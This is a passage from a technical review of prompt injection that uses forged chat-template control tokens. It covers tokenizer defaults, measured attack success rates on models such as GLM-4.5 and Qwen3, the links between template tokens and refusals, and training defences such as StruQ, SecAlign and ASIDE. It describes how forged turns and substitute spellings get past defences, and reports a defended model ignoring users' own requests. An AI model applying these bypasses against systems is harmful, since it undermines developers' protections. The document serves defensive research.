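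Qwen3 is the only family on which researchers ran both the role probes and the fixed-bytes test, and the findings agree fairly well. The text of the markers accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, and users' messages inside tool markers still had a Userness of 76% on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Neither study applied the role probes to Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 or Seed-OSS-36B, the models on which reserved ids mattered most. The 1,000 agent attacks all used gpt-oss-20b, which Zhan and colleagues did not test. Like Qwen3-8B in its usual mode, gpt-oss-20b reasons before it acts, so it may be one of the models that can infer a new turn from text alone.

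The frames around the command don't isolate the effect of style either, because one of the five with the highest Userness used the spelling of gpt-oss's own markers, which may have reached the model as reserved tokens. A role probe could also miss some of a reserved token's effect. It measures how the model represents the words after a marker, but the token could influence the model's next action directly, without changing that representation.

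Running the role probes on the three byte-identical prompts would connect the two accounts. If splitting the markers lowers both the attack's success and the Userness of the attacker's instruction, the reserved token probably works by making the instruction seem to come from the user. If success falls but Userness stays the same, the token affects the model's decision in some other way, and a detector based on role probes would miss that effect.

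### Refusals that depend on the template

Genuine markers may also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. The last few tokens before a reply always come from the template. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested several safety-trained models and found that their decisions about safety relied too heavily on information gathered at these tokens. The paper links this reliance to the success of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

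Studies of models' internal states support a role for these tokens. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at a later point. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) found that in most base models, neurons involved in refusal responded to the harmful words themselves, while in the chat versions they responded at the template tokens after the harmful request. Chat training apparently moved an existing response later in the prompt.

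Much of the effect of safety training also appears immediately after the template. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared the predictions of Llama and Gemma models with and without safety training on harmful material, and found the largest differences in the first few tokens of the reply. Models without safety training also looked much safer when they were made to begin with a refusal. This helps explain why prefilling attacks work so well, since they replace the tokens where safety training has changed the model's predictions most.

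These findings fit the earlier result by Jiang and colleagues, in which Llama 3 answered half of a set of harmful requests once they removed its markers. But the findings don't show that refusals need reserved ids. The template tokens come after the whole request and are the same every time, so they are a convenient place for a model to compute whether to refuse, whatever their ids are. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the bytes fixed, encoding the genuine markers after a harmful request as subwords, and counting refusals. If the model refused as often as before, the position of these tokens would matter more than their reserved vectors.

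If refusals fell sharply, a server that accidentally encoded its own markers as subwords would weaken the effect of the model's safety training. With either result, the model would still depend on a few tokens in one place. Leong and colleagues report that making safety decisions less dependent on the template is a promising way to make models less vulnerable to jailbreaks.

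## Keeping control tokens out of untrusted text

Whoever runs the tokenizer decides whether a typed marker reaches the model as a reserved token id. A developer can reject text that contains a marker, delete or escape the marker, encode it as subwords, or build the prompt from ids so that the tokenizer never looks for markers in untrusted text. These methods differ in how well they prevent forgery and how they affect honest users' text.

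### One typed marker, handled six ways

tiktoken's *core.py*, the main file of OpenAI's open-source tokenizer, includes a worked example with the marker that ends a document. The marker is the word "endoftext" with a vertical bar and an angle bracket on either side, and its reserved id in the example is 50256. Suppose someone types those characters into a chat message.

| What the server does | What the model receives for the marker | Effect on the message |
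|---|---|---|
| Treats it as a genuine marker | 50256 | None, but the forgery gets the reserved id |
| Rejects the message | Nothing | The request fails |
| Deletes the marker | Nothing | Part of the message disappears |
| Escapes the angle brackets as in HTML | Subwords for a longer string, with the codes for "lt" and "gt" in place of the brackets | The wording changes |
| Encodes the marker as subwords | 27, 91, 437, 1659, 5239, 91, 29 | None |
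| Builds the prompt from ids | 27, 91, 437, 1659, 5239, 91, 29 | None |

The seven ids stand for the opening bracket, a bar, "end", "of", "text", another bar and the closing bracket. They decode to exactly what the person typed.

Rejecting any message that contains a marker is the safest option for the model, but the most inconvenient for people with a good reason to mention one. A program that indexes thousands of documents may stop halfway because one of them explains how chat templates work. Deleting the marker avoids the error but can make a question meaningless, for example when a user asks what that marker does. The software also has to repeat the deletion until no markers remain, because removing one can join the text on either side into another. StruQ, a defence that also retrains the model, filters its input by deletion.

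The methods in the last two rows of the table produce the same tokens but fail in different ways. Encoding a marker as subwords usually means changing an option on a tokenizer that would otherwise convert the marker to a control token. If a developer forgets the option in one part of the program, that part still accepts forged markers. When a server builds the prompt from ids, it adds its own markers as numbers and sends all other text through an encoder that can't produce them, so there is no option to forget.

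Either protection is lost if a later program turns the ids back into text and tokenizes the whole prompt again, because the seven subwords then become the single id 50256. Zhan and colleagues conclude that "the defence belongs at the tokenizer call rather than in the string."

### What common software does by default

Many developers never change a tokenizer's settings, so the defaults decide what happens in much of the software that people use.

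| Software | Default treatment of a marker typed into text |
|---|---|
| tiktoken | Raises an error |
| Hugging Face tokenizers | One reserved id |
| vLLM 0.11.0 | One reserved id |
| llama.cpp's tokenizing service | One reserved id |
| Mistral's tokenizers after the first version | Subwords |
| Harmony library, function for text | Subwords |

According to comments in the code, tiktoken's error is a precaution, since special tokens can trick a model into unwanted behaviour. A developer can allow particular markers by name, or switch off the check so that markers are split into subwords. In this version of the code, however, a related function that returns the ids as a numerical array passes the full list of special tokens to the encoder, whatever the developer has allowed. A developer who switched off the check there and expected subwords would apparently get reserved ids.

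By default, Hugging Face's tokenizers turn control-token strings in text into real control tokens, according to *Tokenizer*, the library's reference page for them. Developers can prevent this by turning on an option called `split_special_tokens`, which Willison says was added in August 2023. The start-of-text marker `<s>` is one token with the option off and three with it on. The option applies to the whole string, so using it on a finished prompt also splits the template's genuine markers. Developers therefore have to tokenize the messages separately from the template.

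Zhan and colleagues tested six chat and tool markers in vLLM 0.11.0, and all six became reserved token ids in both user messages and tool results. OpenAI's gpt-oss may be an exception, because vLLM's *harmony utils* loads OpenAI's own Harmony encoding for that model.

Mistral, a French AI company, used to write its markers as ordinary text, with INST in square brackets around each user message. A user could type the same characters and break the template. Mistral's *Control Tokens* describes the replacement, used in every tokenizer after the first version. Each marker is now an id that the tokenizer never produces from text, and the server places these ids around the encoded text. The bracketed names are now only a way for people to write about the markers. The change also shortens prompts, because each marker used to take about three tokens.

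OpenAI's openai_harmony library has a similar design. In its *encoding.rs*, one function adds markers and another adds text. The marker function raises an error unless a marker encodes to exactly one id. The text function uses an encoder that ignores special tokens, so a marker typed into any text that passes through it becomes subwords. The file also lists a pair of markers for the beginning and end of untrusted text. The library can use a marker only if the model's encoding assigns a token to it, so the list alone doesn't show that gpt-oss was trained with this pair.

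The software provides these guarantees, and another program can run the same model without them. For example, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, applies a chat template to Mistral's Ministral 3 that produces a single string with the markers written as text.

### Keeping track of who wrote what

The template engine in llama.cpp can record which characters of a prompt came from the user. It labels each piece of text as input or template and keeps the finished prompt as a list of these pieces, because a plain string would lose the labels. If a user types a forged system turn, the list has three pieces: the template's opening, the whole user message with its forged markers, and the template's closing. The server can then look for special tokens only in the first and third.

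The labels must stay attached to the text when the template changes it. Changing a message to capitals keeps its label, and placing two pieces side by side keeps both labels. But when a template merges pieces with the "join" operation, the result is labelled as input only if every piece was. By that rule, user text joined to the template's own text would lose its label, and a forged marker inside it could pass for a genuine one.

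Labelling can also break templates that work without it. Some templates build a marker by putting brackets around the role name. Because the role name arrives with the message, the engine treats it as input, and the server would no longer recognise the marker. Other templates add a space before each message, and the tokenizer can normally merge that space with the first word. With labelling on, the space belongs to the template and becomes a separate token.

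A program has to switch labelling on and then use the labels. In a copy of llama.cpp's *chat.cpp* that a user uploaded to Hugging Face, the function that runs the template has a setting for labelling but then joins the pieces into one plain string, so code that gets its prompt from this function receives no labels. Other versions may differ.

Some templates in the Harmony format raise an error when a message contains certain channel markers. Code in the same llama.cpp file disables this check, and a comment describes the change as a temporary hack to stop the error.

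llama.cpp also offers tokenization as a separate service. A code change on GitLink added a setting that makes this service treat special tokens as plain text. The default remains to recognise them, which was previously the only possibility.

### What hosted services reveal

OpenAI's published code includes two defences, the error in tiktoken and the separate functions in Harmony, but it doesn't show which settings the company uses in ChatGPT or its paid API. The same limit applies to Anthropic, Google and Meta, because code or documentation for an open model doesn't establish how a hosted service encodes a user's message.

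Outsiders can sometimes infer how a service encodes a typed marker from the number of tokens it counts. In the forum thread *What are the custom special tokens in tiktoken/token libraries?*, a user reported that OpenAI's services mostly do not convert typed markers into control tokens. With babbage-002, an older text-completion model, the turn-opening marker counted as six input tokens, while the end-of-document marker counted as one. This is one user's measurement, and chat models may work differently.

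Attack success rates also suggest how hosts encode typed markers. On GLM-4.5, Zhan and colleagues' attack succeeded 71.5% of the time with reserved markers, the same rate Chang and colleagues had obtained through a commercial host. With markers encoded as subwords, the rate was only 11.1%, so that host was probably converting typed markers into reserved ids. The results for Qwen3-8B are harder to interpret. The forged template succeeded 65.9% of the time through a host and 84.8% on the researchers' own server, but the plain injection also succeeded less often through the host (10.7% compared with 20.4%), so something other than the encoding of markers must have differed as well.

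Meta's code doesn't make clear how its assistant treats users' messages either. The PyTorch fine-tuning library torchtune encodes marker strings in text as subwords and adds the start and end tokens by id, but this shows only how one training tool works.

### Tool tokens that the standard option misses

The split_special_tokens option covers only the reserved tokens that a model's configuration file flags as special, although its name suggests that it covers them all. It leaves out 12 of Qwen's added tokens, including those around tool calls and tool results. Even with the option on, a typed copy of any of these 12 becomes a single reserved id, without an error or warning.

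To find out how common this is, Zhan and colleagues went through the text-generation models on Hugging Face in order of downloads. They kept every model that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code, until they had 400. Many share a tokenizer, so the 400 models had only 67 distinct configurations. They encoded every added token with the option on and off, and looked for tokens that were encoded the same way both times.

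In 33 of the 67 configurations, the option missed at least one token used for tool calls, tool results or reasoning. These configurations cover 255 of the 400 models, or 64%. Each leaves between 1 and 19 such tokens exposed, with a median of 4. Four models also have an exposed role marker.

| Model | Added tokens that the option misses | Of these, tool or reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 13 |
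| GLM-4.5 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen3 | 12 | 6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss | 0 | 0 |

The researchers counted a token only if typing it into a message put its reserved id into the finished prompt. They left out tokens the template would have added anyway. An extra copy of one of those tokens inside a tool result could still create a false boundary, so the true number of exposed tokens is probably higher.

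In 2024, Willison expected Hugging Face's function for applying chat templates to handle typed markers correctly, but wanted confirmation. The census shows that applying the template does not stop typed text from becoming a reserved id, at least for the exposed tokens in these 33 configurations.

Zhan and colleagues tested whether the exposed tokens matter by building a forgery from them alone. It ended the genuine tool result and opened a fake one containing the attacker's instruction. They measured the identity gap, which is the drop in attack success when the same markers arrive as subwords instead of control tokens, and compared it with the gap for their original forgery of a system turn.

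| Model | Identity gap, fake system turn (points) | Identity gap, fake tool result (points) | Success lost by faking a tool result instead of a system turn (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 60.2 | 15.7 | 50.7 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 58.8 | 9.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.7 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4 | 11.7 | 25.2 |

The fake tool result is a weaker attack than the fake system turn on every model, which makes sense because models learn to give tool results little authority. But the standard option doesn't reduce its success. On GLM-4.5, the fake system turn worked about 71% of the time, which implies that the fake tool result worked about 21% of the time. Encoding the fake tool result's markers as subwords would have prevented roughly three quarters of those successes. On Seed-OSS-36B, it would have prevented about a quarter, by the same estimate.

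Developers could fix this vulnerability by flagging the tool tokens as special, as the Llama and gpt-oss configurations do for all their control tokens. But software often drops special tokens from a model's output, so an application that searches the output for tool calls might no longer find them.

### An encoder that covers every reserved token

A developer who discovers the option's limits might bypass it and call the byte pair encoding program directly, since that program doesn't recognise added tokens. Zhan and colleagues warn that this fails silently too. Before byte pair encoding, a tokenizer normally puts accented letters into a standard form, cuts the text into word-sized pieces and translates each byte into the symbols that the vocabulary uses. Without these steps, the program drops leading spaces, discards some accents and returns nothing for an emoji. Control markers contain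 only plain characters, so testing the shortcut on them won't reveal these errors.

Their own encoder keeps the preparation and removes only the search for added tokens:

1. Split the prompt into trusted parts, such as the template and the developer's instructions, and untrusted parts, such as tool results.
2. Encode the trusted parts in the usual way, which gives the genuine markers their reserved ids.
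3. Encode the untrusted parts with a copy of the tokenizer that no longer searches for added tokens, whether or not the configuration flags them as special.
4. Join the lists of ids and send them to the model without converting them back into text.

The method needs no training, and the untrusted text still decodes to the same bytes. However, the server must know where the untrusted text begins and ends. It can use message boundaries for this, but these don't help if an application pastes a web page into its own system message and treats the whole message as trusted.

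Some tokenizers need an extra step. Kimi K2 has five tool tokens whose ids lie inside the ordinary vocabulary, so byte pair encoding might produce them even without the search for control tokens. In such cases, the encoder splits the text into the fewest vocabulary tokens it can without using a reserved id. This is always possible because every byte has its own token.

The encoder has almost no effect on ordinary text. Zhan and colleagues ran it on 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and 17 from InjecAgent, using the tokenizers of three models, and no tokens changed. They also gave an agent 57 harmless AgentDojo tasks, three times each. It completed 69.0% with the defence and 64.9% without. That difference is within the noise, and the test was too small to detect a change of less than about 14 points, so the unchanged tokens are better evidence that the encoder leaves ordinary text intact.

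Encoding control markers in untrusted text as ordinary subwords deprives attackers only of the advantage of the reserved id. Attackers who search for substitute spellings regain most of the success they lost.

### Why HTML escaping protects some formats

Many applications fill in prompts with the same template tools that web developers use to fill in pages. One of these is Handlebars, which is supported by Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI applications. A developer writes the fixed part of the prompt and leaves a named slot for outside text. Handlebars escapes the text for HTML if the slot's name is in double braces, and inserts it unchanged if the name is in triple braces.

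Escaping replaces characters that have a function in web pages, including angle brackets, quotation marks and the ampersand. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) examined which role markers this breaks. It breaks all the markers in ChatML (the turn format Qwen uses), in Llama 3's format and in prompts that use XML tags, because they are written with angle brackets. Labels such as "Human:" and Markdown headings, which start with hash signs, pass through unchanged. Llama 2 used both angle and square brackets, and a third of its markers survive.

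Rashidi then tested the effect on four models with 16 scenarios, such as summarising a document or sorting email. The outside text contained a forged turn with an order to abandon the task and write a code word. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, obeyed.

| Style of the forged turn | Markers that survive escaping | Success without escaping | Success with escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
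| No markers, only the order | – | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | All | 88% | 88% |
| "Human:" and "Assistant:" | All | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | One third | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML | None | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | None | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags | None | 94% | 75% |

Escaping helped only where it broke the markers. Each figure comes from only 48 trials, so small differences mean little. The effect was hard to see in models that obeyed almost any order. Across all styles, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed 97% of the forged turns without escaping and 91% with it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none in either case. In a second test, where the order was to reveal a secret from the system instructions, escaping had no statistically clear effect on any of the four models.

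The rows can't be compared directly, because Rashidi wrote the developer's part of the prompt in the same style as the forgery. The genuine markers around the outside text may explain the low success rates for Llama 2 and ChatML. Rashidi also didn't test an attacker's obvious response, which is to use Markdown headings against a ChatML prompt.

All the markers in this study reached the models as ordinary text inside a single user message, so the results concern the markers' spelling, not their reserved ids. Rashidi expects escaping to matter more on a server that converts typed markers into reserved ids. That seems likely for markers in angle brackets, because the tokenizer looks for an exact match and escaping prevents one. Escaping would not help with the square-bracketed markers that llama.cpp writes out for Mistral's models.

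Escaping also damages legitimate text. It replaces every less-than sign in a program and every quotation mark in a customer's letter with a code. Models can usually read these codes, but they may copy them into their answers. Rashidi recommends leaving escaping on and adding a defence designed for the chat format in use. If the server already encodes outside text as subwords, escaping adds little protection against reserved ids and still changes the text.

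### Documents that mention control tokens

Untrusted text can contain markers for legitimate reasons. A programmer may ask an assistant to find a bug in a chat template, or a search tool may return a tokenizer's documentation. If the server converts these markers to control tokens, the model's input contains turns that begin and end in the middle of a document. If the server encodes them as ordinary subwords instead, the model receives the text as written and can discuss it. These subwords differ from the control tokens in a genuine prompt, so the model has to recognise the marker by its spelling.

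Training data raises the same problem, since text from the web includes code and tutorials about chat formats. If the training software converts every marker it finds into a reserved token, the token will appear where no turn begins, which could weaken its link to real boundaries. PyTorch's torchtune splits marker strings in the text into subwords instead, although according to a comment in the code, developers should pass in only text without special tokens. The Harmony library uses the same code to prepare training conversations and live prompts, so the markers it adds to training data are also reserved ids.

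Encoding markers in training text as subwords keeps that text from changing the reserved token's meaning, but it also teaches the model what the marker looks like spelled out. Qwen3-8B may have learned to respond to the spelling of its own markers this way. A developer could prevent both problems by deleting the strings from the training data, but the model would then know less about chat templates and be worse at helping the programmers who work on them. A compromise would be to keep the documentation but remove complete imitation conversations, which are more likely to teach the model to treat a spelled-out marker as the start of a turn.

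## Training and architectures that separate instructions from data

Encoding outside text as subwords stops a forged marker from getting its reserved id, but the model still reads the attacker's words and may follow them because they sound like a user's. Developers can also change the model itself so that it gives more weight to a passage's source than to its style. The simplest methods train the model to respect reserved delimiters. Others attach a signal to every token or send control information through a separate part of the network.

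*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces both prompt injection and SQL injection to sending commands and data over the same channel. Early payphones had the same flaw. A tone on the voice line signalled that a caller had hung up. People imitated it with a toy whistle to call for free until telephone companies separated the signals from the voice.

### StruQ's delimiters and filter

In StruQ, the application supplies the instruction and the data separately. A program then combines them in a fixed format that uses reserved tokens where an older plain-text format used hash marks, colons and the words "instruction", "input" and "response". Each reserved token starts with the vector of the text it replaces, because fine-tuning was too short to teach the model a new token from scratch.

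The program also deletes any copy of the delimiters from the data, repeating the search until it finds none. It deletes pairs of ordinary hash marks too, because attackers had some success using them in place of the delimiters. A document with Markdown headings would therefore lose some of its formatting.

The training data teaches the model to ignore instructions in the data. Suppose that one example asks whether an email is trying to sell something. Half of the examples stay as they are. In a quarter, StruQ adds an instruction from another example to the end of the email, such as a request for a recipe. In the remaining quarter, it first adds imitation delimiters and a fake answer about the email, as if the model had finished that task, and then the new instruction. The correct output always answers only the original question. (Examples without any data stay unchanged, since they have nowhere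 to plant an instruction.)

The planted instructions come from the same dataset as the genuine ones, so the model has to learn to tell them apart by position rather than content. Chen and colleagues suspect this is why StruQ did better than an earlier defence, whose planted instructions differed from its genuine ones.

The strongest handwritten attack copied the real delimiters and added a fake answer. It succeeded 96% of the time on an undefended 7-billion-parameter Llama model and never on the StruQ version. No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time on the StruQ version of either model tested. StruQ hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers.

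To find out what the reserved tokens contributed, Chen and colleagues trained five versions of the Llama model with different combinations of reserved and plain-text delimiters. The best delimiter forgery succeeded 1% of the time against each version. A judge preferred the model's answers to an older model's 67.6% of the time with only reserved tokens, 66.0% with only plain text, and 60.2% to 64.0% with mixtures of the two. In this test, reserved tokens improved the answers but not the measured security, perhaps because the filter and the training had left so little to improve.

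Even with plain-text delimiters and no filter, training cut the success rate of the most successful of six attacks from 41% to 0%. None of the six used exact copies of the real delimiters, which Chen and colleagues say would still work without the filter. The choice of training examples also mattered. When the researchers trained the model to reject any input with the wrong delimiters, the most successful attack worked 70% of the time, more often than with no defence.

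### SecAlign and the cost of ignoring instructions

StruQ trains the model only to produce the right answer. *SecAlign* (2024) also trains it to avoid the answer that the attacker wants. Each training input x contains a planted instruction and comes with a good answer, which follows the genuine instruction, and a bad answer, which follows the planted one. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good | x) / p₀(good | x)) − log(p(bad | x) / p₀(bad | x))])

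Here p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability under the original model, σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z), and β is a constant. At the start p equals p₀, so the difference in square brackets is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more probable relative to the bad one.

This method seemed to have almost no side effects until *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a larger model and on agents. The table gives the paper's results for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

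| Training | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeed | InjecAgent attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 14.7% | 53.8% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Planted instruction always at the end, answers by the model itself | 15.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Varied position, answers by an older OpenAI model | 15.5% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Varied position, answers by GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% | 28.5% |
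| Meta-SecAlign: varied position, answers by the model itself | 84.5% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

SecAlign's perfect score against attacks is misleading because the model carries out almost no instructions, including the user's. SecAlign's training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction is often the user's request. When a user asked a model with this fault to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty reply.

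Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data instead. It also has the original model write both the good and bad answers, so that training doesn't push the model towards another model's style. In the table, using only one of these changes gave much worse results, which suggests that the combination matters.

The rise in completed tasks above the undefended model's 59.8% is specific to this Llama model, which before the training often failed to call a tool or called tools in a loop. Results for Qwen3.6-27B are probably more typical. With Qwen's reasoning switched off, Meta-SecAlign cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 26.7% to 2.2%, while completed tasks fell only from 89.7% to 87.6%.

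Training a model to ignore instructions in data can make it better at working with text that contains them, which it must do to translate a manual, for example. Chen and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter model to rephrase commands without carrying them out. Its success rate rose from 19.8% before the training to 78.9% after, because the original model tended to follow the commands.

### More than two levels of authority

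StruQ divides the input into instructions and data. Wallace and colleagues' 2024 instruction hierarchy extends the idea to several levels, with system messages outranking user messages, which outrank tool results. OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini, and gpt-oss ranks roles on the same principle.

The Meta-SecAlign study also tested commercial models by placing the attacker's text in a tool result. GPT-5 followed only 0.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo, but 52.6% of the planted instructions in SEP, a set of ordinary text tasks. Gemini 3 Pro followed 2.3% and 74.6%. Meta-SecAlign's Llama followed only 4.0% in SEP. Many of SEP's planted instructions are harmless questions, such as what a bed is mainly used for, so the commercial models may have learned to resist harmful orders in tool results without learning to ignore instructions there in general. The companies don't disclose all their defences,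 so the commercial results can't be credited to the hierarchy alone.

### Tokens optimised for security

All these methods retrain the model for everyone who uses it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, freeze the model and train only five new reserved tokens. Developers can put these tokens before the input for protection, or leave them out to get the original model.

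Training uses StruQ's examples and adjusts the new vectors t to minimise −log p(y | t, x), where x is the input, including its planted instruction, and y is the right answer. For a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, training adjusts 20,480 numbers in total, which took an hour on four processors. An attacker has little reason to forge these tokens, because they grant no authority and only make the model more cautious.

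Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the defensive tokens lowered the average attack success rate on InjecAgent from 26.6% to 5.2%, with almost no loss of quality on ordinary requests. Retraining the models worked somewhat better on that test. Written warnings in the prompt worked much worse than the tokens, probably because ordinary words can't produce vectors like those of the defensive tokens. In Llama 3.1, the absolute values in an ordinary token's vector add up to 34 on average, compared with 4,332 for a defensive token.

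The position of the tokens affected how well the model handled ordinary requests. When Chen and colleagues trained five tokens for the end of the input instead, attacks failed, but the model's score on ordinary requests fell from 29.1 to 5.1.

Attackers who can optimise their text against the particular model still succeed about half the time against several of these defences.

### A signal on every token

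A delimiter appears only once, so the model has to track which section each later token belongs to. Any text that seems to end the section can disrupt this tracking. Another approach is to mark every token with its source, which is already available to the server from the structure of the request.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) does this by adding a second vector to each token's usual one:

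input vector = E[token] + S[role]

E is the ordinary table of input vectors, and S is a small table with one row for each of four levels of authority. The word "delete" therefore has one vector in a user's message and another in a web page. The model learns S during instruction tuning, along with its other parameters. The idea comes from BERT, an older language model that used such vectors to tell two passages apart. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds a second learned table of role vectors, which a later part of the model uses to adjust individual tokens more finely.

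This kind of signal is harder to forge than a delimiter because the attacker chooses only the tokens. Suppose a web page contains an exact copy of the marker that ends a tool result, followed by a fake message from the user. The server still adds the vector for outside data to the copied marker and to every token of the fake message. To change that, the attacker would have to alter the server's record of where the text came from, so the protection depends on that record being correct.

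A model can also ignore a signal that nobody can forge. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, found that added role vectors did not consistently help models separate instructions from data. They propose rotating the vectors of data tokens instead. ASIDE splits each vector into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The new vector is the same length as the old one and at a right angle to it. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no trainable parameters, and the model can reuse the vectors from its original training. The model still needs fine-tuning to handle the rotated vectors. Zverev and colleagues used about 52,000 ordinary instructions for this, with no attacks included.

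Zverev and colleagues compared six models with and without ASIDE's rotation. The models without it had reserved delimiters and a prompt explaining which text was data. ASIDE raised the score for separating instructions from data by 12 to 44 percentage points. On one set of attacks hidden in text, it lowered the average success rate from 14.7% to 4.9%. On attacks like those in StruQ's training, the rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, a proportionally smaller drop, and barely changed for one of the Llama 2 models. The rotation therefore can't replace training on planted instructions, but they suggest combining the two.

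They also trained a simple classifier for each layer of Llama 3.1 to tell instruction tokens from data tokens using the model's internal state. With added role vectors, the classifier was perfect at the start, but in later layers it did about as well as on the model with delimiters. With the rotation, it stayed more accurate throughout. Perhaps the added vector fades as the model processes the text, which would explain why it helps less.

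To test whether the rotation caused the improvement, Zverev and colleagues gave the planted instruction unrotated vectors, as if it were a genuine instruction, and left the rest of the data rotated. The model then obeyed the planted instruction almost twice as often, although its wording was the same.

ASIDE has been tested only on single exchanges with two kinds of text. An agent's conversation has more roles and many turns, and it includes the model's own earlier replies, which are partly based on outside data. A system with several roles would need a different rotation for each. The software that runs the model must also accept a role for every token, so a server that passes only token ids can't use the method.

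### MANCELLE's control units

With rotated vectors, instructions and data still share one sequence. MANCELLE, which Castillo and colleagues presented in 2026, puts control information in a separate input. It extends conditional training from two labels, good and bad, to hundreds, and gives them to the model directly, so the model doesn't have to infer them from the text.

The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. The network can approximately reconstruct the original state from this list. Each position in the list is called a feature, and many features are active only for a recognisable theme, such as mortgages or database operations.

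Castillo and colleagues started with 65,536 features from Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They removed features that were very rare, very common or hard to interpret, which left 16,261. A language model judged how interpretable each feature was, and the researchers agreed with about 80% of its decisions in a sample of 150. They then grouped features with similar descriptions and chose the groups that best covered the training text. This produced 844 control units, each with a written description and typically about five features.

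To label the training data, they divided documents into segments of 128 Gemma tokens and ran each segment through Gemma separately. A unit counts as active if any of its features is active anywhere in the segment. The label lists some of the most active units as positive and some inactive ones as negative, and leaves out the rest. The number of units listed varies between segments so that the model doesn't depend on a fixed number.

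### An encoder that text can read but not change

MANCELLE has two networks of 27 layers each: an encoder that reads the control units and a decoder that reads the text. The decoder predicts the next token as an ordinary language model does, but each of its layers can also draw on the encoder's output. No information passes from the decoder to the encoder, so the text cannot alter how the encoder represents the control units.

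A model could still predict the next segment without using the encoder if the earlier text gave enough clues. Castillo and colleagues therefore cut documents apart at 15% of the boundaries between segments and shuffled the pieces, which teaches the model to change the subject when the controls require it. For example, a page about gardening might continue with mortgage law. The earlier text is then a poor guide to the next segment, but the positive units indicate finance. At these cuts, the negative units are those that the original continuation would have activated most, so here they might indicate plants.

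The training loss has two parts:

loss = L(text) + 0.1 × L(units)

L(text) is the average of −log p(next token | earlier text, control units). L(units) measures how well the decoder predicts which units will be active in the next segment. The second term is necessary because the training labels come from the text that the model has to predict. When the model writes new text, there is nothing to label yet, so the model has to supply its own controls.

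### What the controls add to the context

Let C be the earlier text, Y the next segment and F its control units. The entropy H(Y | C) measures how uncertain the next segment remains once C is known. The controls reduce this uncertainty by

I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

Suppose that eight continuations are equally likely after some text. This is an uncertainty of 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to identify one of them. If the controls rule out all but two, 1 bit remains, so they have added 2 bits. If the earlier text had already narrowed the choice to the same two, the controls would have added nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

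For a segment Y of L tokens, a model that ignores the controls F and predicts only from the context C has an average loss per token of at least H(Y | C) / L. A model that uses the controls perfectly can reach H(Y | C, F) / L. The difference, I(Y; F | C) / L, is how much training rewards the model for using the controls. Cutting up documents increases this reward by making the next segment less predictable from C.

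MANCELLE's controls improve its text prediction only during training. In ordinary use, the model predicts the controls from the earlier text, so they add no information about the next segment beyond what that text contains, and I(Y; F | C) is zero. But the model has learned to depend on the controls, so a developer can steer its output by setting them.

In smaller models, cutting up documents made steering 12.2% stronger at the highest setting without making the replies less fluent.

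### Steering and resistance to counter-prompts

Castillo and colleagues tested steering by asking for replies that answered an ordinary question while expressing an unrelated theme. In one case, the question was why Kobe beef is so expensive and the theme was loans and mortgages. With steering at full strength, MANCELLE described the beef as "analogous to a blue-chip stock" and wrote about credit risk and liquidity. The reply clearly expressed the theme but did not explain the price of beef very well.

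MANCELLE, a model with 3 billion parameters, got its controls from either 144 example texts or a one-sentence description. The comparison models were Pythia, an open model of similar size, and Qwen2.5, which had trained on over 10 trillion tokens compared with MANCELLE's 500 billion. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the theme and for fluency. Unsteered replies scored about 0.3 for the theme.

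They then attacked the steering in three ways, each adding something to the user's question to remove the theme. In the first, a language model proposed up to eight counter-prompts. In the second, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to write the counter-prompts. In the third, they added four input vectors that were optimised directly against the model and that no typed text could reproduce exactly.

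| Model and steering method | Theme score | Fluency | Theme score kept after proposed prompts | Themes removed by the trained attacker | Theme score kept after optimised vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE, example texts | 1.31 | 0.97 | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| MANCELLE, one sentence | 1.14 | 0.93 | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow steering prompts | 1.61 | 1.08 | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |
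| Qwen2.5, steering prompt | 1.19 | 1.57 | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
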